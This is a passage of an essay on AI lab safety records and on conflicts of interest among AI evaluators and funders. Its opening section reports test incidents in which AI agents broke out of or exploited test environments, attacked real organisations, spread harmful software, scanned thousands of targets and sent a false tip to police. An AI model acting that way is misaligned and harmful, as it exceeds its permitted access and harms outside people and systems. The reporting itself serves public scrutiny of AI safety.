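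Anthropic began to check its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and published its findings within about a week. One Claude model had got into a working database, another had published harmful software that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). Anthropic announced the fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). In October it added that a Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which treated the message as spam.

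Anthropic argued that its cases differed from OpenAI's because its test environment had been open to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of one that was meant to be closed (Horne, 2026, in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*). That difference matters, since a model that breaks through a barrier is more worrying than one that uses access left open to it. But the Claude models still attacked real organisations once they were outside the test environment, and Anthropic later retreated from a letter to Congress that blamed the incidents on the faulty set-up.

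Luck also affected which labs had incidents. Irregular, a contractor, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems, and it said that Meta's case involved the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The number of cases each lab has reported is also a poor guide to how the labs differ, because a company that reviews 141,000 test runs will find things that a less thorough company would miss. xAI's absence from Ortutay's timeline doesn't show that its agents behaved well.

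The labs' disclosures are easier to compare. Anthropic was quick and thorough in July, but it looked only after a rival's embarrassment prompted it to, and it took almost twelve weeks to report the false tip. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal what its agent had done. Google was the least open of the three, because it said nothing for about four months and then spoke only when a journalist asked. OpenAI let outsiders investigate its worst incident, and Anthropic has since given METR desks in its offices, but both companies chose whom to admit.

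### California's safety laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers that failed to do so. Anthropic withheld its support at first and asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted some of these changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

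Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill more plainly than Anthropic did, but few people would call xAI the most careful lab for that reason. A company's position on a law is therefore limited evidence of how it behaves internally.

SB 53, the weaker law that California passed in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and urged Newsom to let companies comply by meeting European or federal standards instead. Amodei says, in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. That is his own account, but Anthropic publicly supported the bill when opposing state regulation was safer for its relations with the federal government.

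Anthropic's record on state laws is clearly better than OpenAI's, Google's or Meta's, but the company weakened that record by later drafting a federal bill that would have overridden parts of SB 53.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic sells its models to the US military, but it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and military contractors.

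Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

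Mowshowitz, who harshly criticized the revised safety policy, thinks Anthropic deserves credit for its stand in the dispute with the government. He has more hope for a stand that a lab takes now than for a promise to take one later. The dispute is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, because the company could have ended it by agreeing to the government's terms. But the dispute concerned how a customer may use a model, so it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a model that it badly wanted to sell. Anthropic also doesn't refuse military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the labs that once banned military uses and gradually reversed course, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

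### An outside rating

The AI Safety Index grades the companies on a common scale twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, a panel of technical and governance experts assessed nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for preventing an AI from causing human extinction), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel relied on public information and what the companies supplied. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

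| Company | Score out of 4 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI overtook the others in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. The scores come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

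Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points but falls 1.34 points short of an A. The top three companies are much closer to one another than to the companies at the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F for existential safety in the previous edition, from December 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the ranking, has ties to companies in it. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute, and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. If both ties had shaped the results, Anthropic and xAI should both have done well, but xAI failed. The institute also campaigns for strict regulation of AI, so low marks for everyone help its case. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the previous edition's poor grades on a lack of regulation. The institute describes its panel as independent, but the reviewers' own grants, past jobs and shares matter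 as much as the institute's ties, and are worth checking before relying on a gap as small as 0.38 points.

The index also rewards companies for publishing a lot, which Anthropic does, but a company can document a danger thoroughly without reducing it. The index came out in early July, before any lab had disclosed that its agents had hacked outsiders and before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The next edition may rank the top companies differently.

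### The case for backing the most careful lab

Anthropic's main argument for its existence is the "race to the top", Amodei's hope that rivals will copy a leader's good practices. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on these frameworks.

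It's hard to know how much of this would have happened without Anthropic. METR was promoting the same idea to several companies, and a nonprofit can do that without building a frontier model. OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic, which searched its own test records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Bad practices can spread as easily as good ones, which is why Williams and Freund worry about who will copy the revised policy.

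Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he also thinks that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligent AI safely, and that the benefits do not currently justify the risk. He would prefer an enforced agreement that nobody builds it until people understand far better how to do so safely. Without one, he thinks it is better for some of the people leading its development to be worried about the risk, and he accepts that Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point. His shares give him an interest in judging Anthropic favourably, but a shareholder would be unlikely to want the public to hear his reservations.

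The researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, defended competing more bluntly. After the policy changed, he argued that an international agreement to slow down was no longer plausible, and that in 2026 "racing is the right move" for most people now alive.

The main objection is that even a careful lab puts competitive pressure on the others. Remmelt Ellen makes this argument about the years Anthropic's founders spent at OpenAI. More recently, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its customers threatened to move to Anthropic. The presence of a strong, respectable rival made it more expensive for OpenAI to be careful, even though Anthropic had done nothing wrong.

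Suppose a reckless lab, left to itself, would build superintelligent AI with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a careful lab would reduce that chance to 10 per cent if it got there first. If each lab is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 12.5 per cent, so the careful lab has made the world safer. But if competition makes both labs hurry and adds 3 percentage points to the risk from each, the overall chance becomes 15.5 per cent, which is worse than if the careful lab had never existed. In this example, the careful lab reduces the overall risk only if the added haste raises it by less than 2.5 points. Nobody can measure these quantities, so people who agree about everything Anthropic has done can still disagree about whether it should exist.

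### Better than its rivals, or good enough?

Anthropic is probably more careful than its rivals on state safety laws and on limits to military use. It is also ahead on frameworks and published risk reports, though by less than it was before February 2026. OpenAI has recently done more to stop its own work when something went wrong, but it has also had more reason to. Google DeepMind is close behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the index but handled its incidents less openly, and xAI is well behind all three.

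Comparing the labs can't show whether any of them is careful enough, because the best of them could still be far too dangerous. An airline that crashes on one flight in a hundred is twice as safe as competitors that crash on one in fifty, but no sensible person would fly with it. Even Hubinger, who defends Anthropic, says that it has no plan so far for making superintelligent AI safe.

Comparing the labs helps a safety researcher with offers from Anthropic and xAI, who has good reason to choose Anthropic. But a legislator deciding what the law should allow needs to know whether either lab is good enough, and would be mistaken to ask less of Anthropic because xAI is worse.

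If the race to the top works, Anthropic's better record is a reason to criticise it more harshly, because the other labs copy the leader's faults as well as its good practices. Defenders sometimes draw the opposite conclusion. Nor does the record matter to Maya, the tester whose funder owns shares in the company she is assessing. If the company's new model can help someone make a biological weapon, the weapon will be just as deadly whatever the company's safety record.

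## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

Disclosure is the most common safeguard against conflicts of interest, but in some experiments it made biased advice worse. Stronger remedies, such as paying safety staff in cash or selling shares, reduce the money at stake but don't change friendships or shared beliefs. Only a law could prevent a lab from withdrawing evaluators' access to its models.

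### What the main funder discloses

When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it published its staff's ties to OpenAI. Five months later it stopped publishing such ties by default. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also removed most past disclosures from its website because some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant.

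Staff still have to tell the people who approve grants about relevant relationships. Those people can then take an investigator's friendships into account, but outsiders can't. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the name of someone's partner, but the funder could say that an investigator has a close personal tie to a grantee's senior staff without naming anyone. Readers might still guess the name if the grantee is very small.

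GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, still publishes its staff's relationships. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), last updated in May 2025, even mentions that an employee once rented a flat from a board member of a charity GiveWell funds. The page also discloses that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on GiveWell's board. Two of Anthropic's trustees at the time, Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, ran charities that receive GiveWell's grants. Amodei therefore helped govern an organization that funded the charities of two people who helped oversee her company. GiveWell says that she recuses herself from decisions about them and their charities, and its disclosure allows outsiders to judge the arrangement.

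### Coefficient Giving's current rules

Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might create a conflict. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and staff must update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the lists and may recommend telling the other people who approve the grant about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. The funder also discourages staff from taking seats on grantees' boards, such as the one Karnofsky held at OpenAI.

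The wording was slightly stricter in 2025, when Open Philanthropy said that its legal team listed "material conflicts" that the investigator had to act on. In the current version, the team "recommends" measures. The change may mean little, because the current version still refers to "required" steps.

A bigger weakness is that the policy covers the private interests of individual staff but not an interest the whole organisation shares. If Good Ventures owns Anthropic shares, every investigator's budget depends on them, whatever is on the investigator's own list. The public summary contains no rule for grants that affect a company in which a major donor has a stake, and it mentions no AI company. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but readers of the summary can't tell whether Anthropic is on it. Taken literally, the trading ban would also stop staff from selling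 restricted shares they already own.

In September 2026 Smith asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, about the impression that the funder was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." A published rule on grants that concern Anthropic would give outsiders a way to check his claim.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

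In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure with a game about estimating the value of coins in jars, played by 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, they wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for an accurate guess. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives these details.

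Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed high. For some of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the advice, disclosing how the adviser earned money.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Difference from advisers without a conflict |
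|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | – |
| High guesses, conflict secret | $20.16 | $3.68 |
| High guesses, conflict disclosed | $24.16 | $7.68 |

The jars held $18.16 on average, and people tended to underestimate them, so even advisers without a conflict gave estimates that were too low. Disclosure more than doubled the bias in the advice. The advisers also recorded their own best guesses. Their advice exceeded those guesses by $3.32 when the conflict was secret and by more than $7 when it was disclosed.

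A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

The estimators did not discount the advice enough. According to AcaWiki's summary of the 2005 paper *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, those who knew about the conflict guessed higher than those who didn't. People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some of them read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, but the warnings made no significant difference.

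Later experiments had more favorable results for disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good the earlier advice had been and advisers had reputations to protect. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

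Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unusually easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers a very narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisers gave answers outside it. Listeners who then saw the true value knew that the adviser had lied. Doctors with ties to a drug company usually believe their own advice, so their patients get no such proof. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the distinction between lying and honest bias is sound, and the worry about AI safety researchers is mostly about honest bias.

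Deck and Tracy also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI evaluators face little such competition, because only a few groups can do the work and the labs choose which of them get access.

On this evidence, disclosure should work best where readers soon find out whether the advice was good. Suppose Maya, the tester funded by a foundation that owns shares in the company she assesses, reports that a model's safeguards are hard to break. If hackers break them within a week, her readers will know she was wrong. But if she estimates the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years, they may never learn whether the foundation's shares affected her estimate.

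Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found across six experiments that it could lower people's trust in advice but make them feel more obliged to follow it, because they didn't want to act against the adviser's interests. The pressure weakens when people can decide in private. A congressional aide who meets a likeable expert who discloses ties to Anthropic might feel it, but someone who reads the expert's report at home probably wouldn't.

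None of this justifies secrecy. The experiments measured how disclosure affects one listener at a time, but publishing an interest also helps rival experts and journalists decide which claims to check. People also need to know that a conflict exists before they can ask someone to step aside or sell shares.

### Recusal

If a grantmaker's husband works at Anthropic, she can recuse herself and let a colleague handle grants to groups that assess the company. Recusal keeps her marriage and her household's money from directly influencing those grants, but her colleagues still know which result would please her. It also doesn't stop applicants from toning down their proposals to suit what they guess the funder wants.

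Recusal works badly in a small field. Coefficient Giving considers whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, but one is hardest to find where everyone knows each other, and the replacement may have the same friends. Recusal also loses knowledge, since the person who steps aside often understands the grantee best. Open Philanthropy argued that banning all grants involving personal connections would make it miss some of its best opportunities.

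Recusal can't deal with a conflict of interest that everyone in an organisation shares. A foundation with Anthropic shares could instead let an outside panel choose which evaluators of Anthropic it funds. The panel's members would need to have no shares in the company and no prospect of grants from the foundation.

### Should people who judge a model own shares in its maker?

When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he acknowledged that equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. A reader asked why he was comfortable accepting the equity. The reader thought that, as a basic precaution, people who assess a model should not stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe.

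Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and thought it worst for a company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He added that shares can affect people's choices as well as bias their beliefs, since an employee might see clearly that the company should drop out of the race and still not want to bear the cost. He still accepted the equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate some of it. He also listed personal reasons, including security, freedom in his later career, help for his family and perhaps having children. He said he might give the shares up later if his role or the situation changed.

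He was less sure what the general rule should be. A lab could pay its safety staff entirely in cash without reducing their total pay. But if safety researchers simply refused their shares, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more powerful, and talented people who care about both safety and money might choose to do that work instead.

Suppose Lena decides whether a lab's models pass their safety tests. The lab pays her $300,000 a year in cash and $300,000 in shares, and she now holds shares worth $3 million. If she fails a model and the share price drops by 10 per cent, she loses $300,000, a year's cash pay. If the lab had always paid her $600,000 in cash, she would lose nothing directly, but she would still need her managers' goodwill to keep her job, and her friends would still work there.

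An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that the equity had very little effect, and couldn't recall thinking about it while arguing for something that would cost the company money. Other pressures seemed much stronger to the employee, such as colleagues' opinions, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being an insider. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect a bias.

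The objection is strong, and it fits the medical research in which doctors denied being influenced but their behaviour showed that they were. The reader who first questioned Carlsmith added that a particular decision will rarely be an obvious risk to humanity. When the evidence is ambiguous, even honourable people can find good reasons for the answer that suits them.

The employee may still be right that friends and colleagues matter more than shares. But another participant pointed out that this is a reason to deal with both. Shares are easier to deal with, because a company can change what it pays people but can't easily change who their friends are.

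One participant thought equity could make a warning more persuasive inside the company, because the speaker would lose money along with everyone else. Equity probably makes a warning less persuasive to the public, since many people already suspect that talk of extinction is good for business.

Anthropic already pays its trustees without giving them shares, and it could do the same for the few employees who sign off on its risk reports. Its managers could still fire those employees, however. One forum writer proposed that a member of Anthropic's alignment science team should own no shares and report regularly to the trustees, ideally as their employee. If the trustees employed that person, Anthropic's managers couldn't fire them.

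### Selling the shares

Selling shares in a lab ends the owner's financial stake in it, but the owner gives up any further gains. Giving the shares to a charity, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, transfers the stake to the charity. Before November 2026, owners of Anthropic shares could sell them only in private deals. They can now sell on the Nasdaq once any restrictions expire, which makes it harder for a charity to argue that it has to keep its shares.

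A charity could announce a timetable for selling its shares, such as an eighth of its original holding every three months. It would have none left after two years, and the fixed schedule would help protect it from accusations of timing sales with inside knowledge. Charities that receive new shares from Anthropic's employees each year would also need a rule to sell them on receipt, or the conflict would soon return.

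If a foundation sold its Anthropic shares and bought a broad index fund, it would still own stock in chipmakers and other companies that profit from AI, although its link to any one lab would be weak. Selling also wouldn't remove the foundation's other ties to Anthropic. It could still employ people whose spouses work there and hope that the company's staff will become donors.

A nonprofit can avoid that last problem by refusing such gifts, as METR does. Practice varies, according to a March 2026 survey by Transformer. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, turns down money from frontier labs and their employees, but Epoch AI accepts money from labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from lab staff.

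Anthropic's revised safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Unless the requirement also covers those donations, it will do little to keep reviewers independent.

### Pooled and public money

In a pooled fund, many donors contribute and an independent committee chooses the recipients. If no donor supplies a large part of the pool, none can punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report, which removes most of the pressure to please a particular donor. However, a committee drawn from the donors' circle may still prefer the same mild evaluators that the donors would have chosen.

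Pooling also doesn't change where the money comes from. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and company budgets all depend on the same few companies. A fall in AI share prices would therefore shrink the pool. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund wouldn't count as an independent pool, because Anthropic will own it outright.

A government could charge the labs a fee and assign the evaluators itself. A fee of 0.1 per cent of revenue would have raised about $33 million from Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the $14 million a year that a group of METR's size might cost. A lab couldn't withhold the money after a harsh report. If the law also gave evaluators a right to see unreleased models, they would no longer need to stay on good terms with a lab to keep working.

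Public evaluators could still soften a report in the hope of a job at the lab. The labs can pay far more than governments, and Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Politicians could also pressure evaluators. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has reason to fear an evaluator that answers to the same administration. A fixed budget and a director whom politicians can't easily dismiss would reduce that danger.

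### What auditors must do

Financial auditing relied heavily on disclosure before stricter rules arrived. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and often did both for the same client. Cain recounts that the US Securities and Exchange Commission responded with rules that gave disclosure a prominent role. The next year, the energy company Enron went bankrupt after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose the errors. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that regulation led accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting, although nearly every policy on conflicts of interest still includes disclosure.

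The main US rules for auditors of listed companies would have demanding equivalents in AI.

| Rule for auditors | Equivalent for AI evaluators |
|---|---|
| The audit team and their spouses may not own shares in the client | Nobody assessing a lab, or married to someone who is, could own shares in it |
| The audit firm may not sell the client many kinds of consulting or have close business ties with it | Accenture would have to give up much of its other business with Anthropic |
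| The lead auditor must step aside after five years | Each lab would need several qualified people to take turns |
| The firm must usually wait a year before auditing a client that has hired one of its team as finance chief | Anthropic could not hire an evaluator into a senior safety job and keep using the same group |
| Independent directors, not managers, appoint the auditor | The directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees would appoint its evaluators |

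The ban on shares would be the easiest to adopt, since evaluators would give up little and anyone can understand it. The restriction on hiring would be harder to adopt, because the labs and the evaluators recruit from the same small group of experts.

Even the full set of rules would not solve Maya's problem, because audit firms are funded by fees and their rules don't cover a foundation that pays an evaluator's salary. An AI version would need to extend the ban on owning shares to anyone who provides a large part of an evaluator's budget. If Good Ventures does own Anthropic shares, it would then have to sell them or stop funding groups that assess the company.

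### What drug companies must report

In medicine, both the company that pays and the expert who receives the money must disclose it. Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to US doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals, travel and research funding. The government publishes the reports in a searchable database. Requiring companies to report is sensible because recipients often don't. Cain cites a survey from about 2001 which found that scientific authors disclosed less than 1 per cent of their conflicts in their articles.

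A similar law for AI would make labs list the grants, free tokens, consulting fees and paid travel they give to evaluators, academics, journalists and policy groups. It would have made OpenAI's payment for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark public whatever their contract said, though an annual report might have appeared months after the benchmark. The law would not reduce the payments, and readers would still have to judge how much to trust the recipients' work.

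A register of company payments would also miss most of the money that worries people about Anthropic, because that money will come from foundations and employees. Anthropic's matching shares are an exception, since the company gives them away. When an employee donates through a donor-advised fund, the final recipient may not learn of the gift until years later, and Anthropic may never know who received it. Cain warns that people will go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure. A law that covered labs but not the providers of these funds would give donors an easy way to avoid disclosure.
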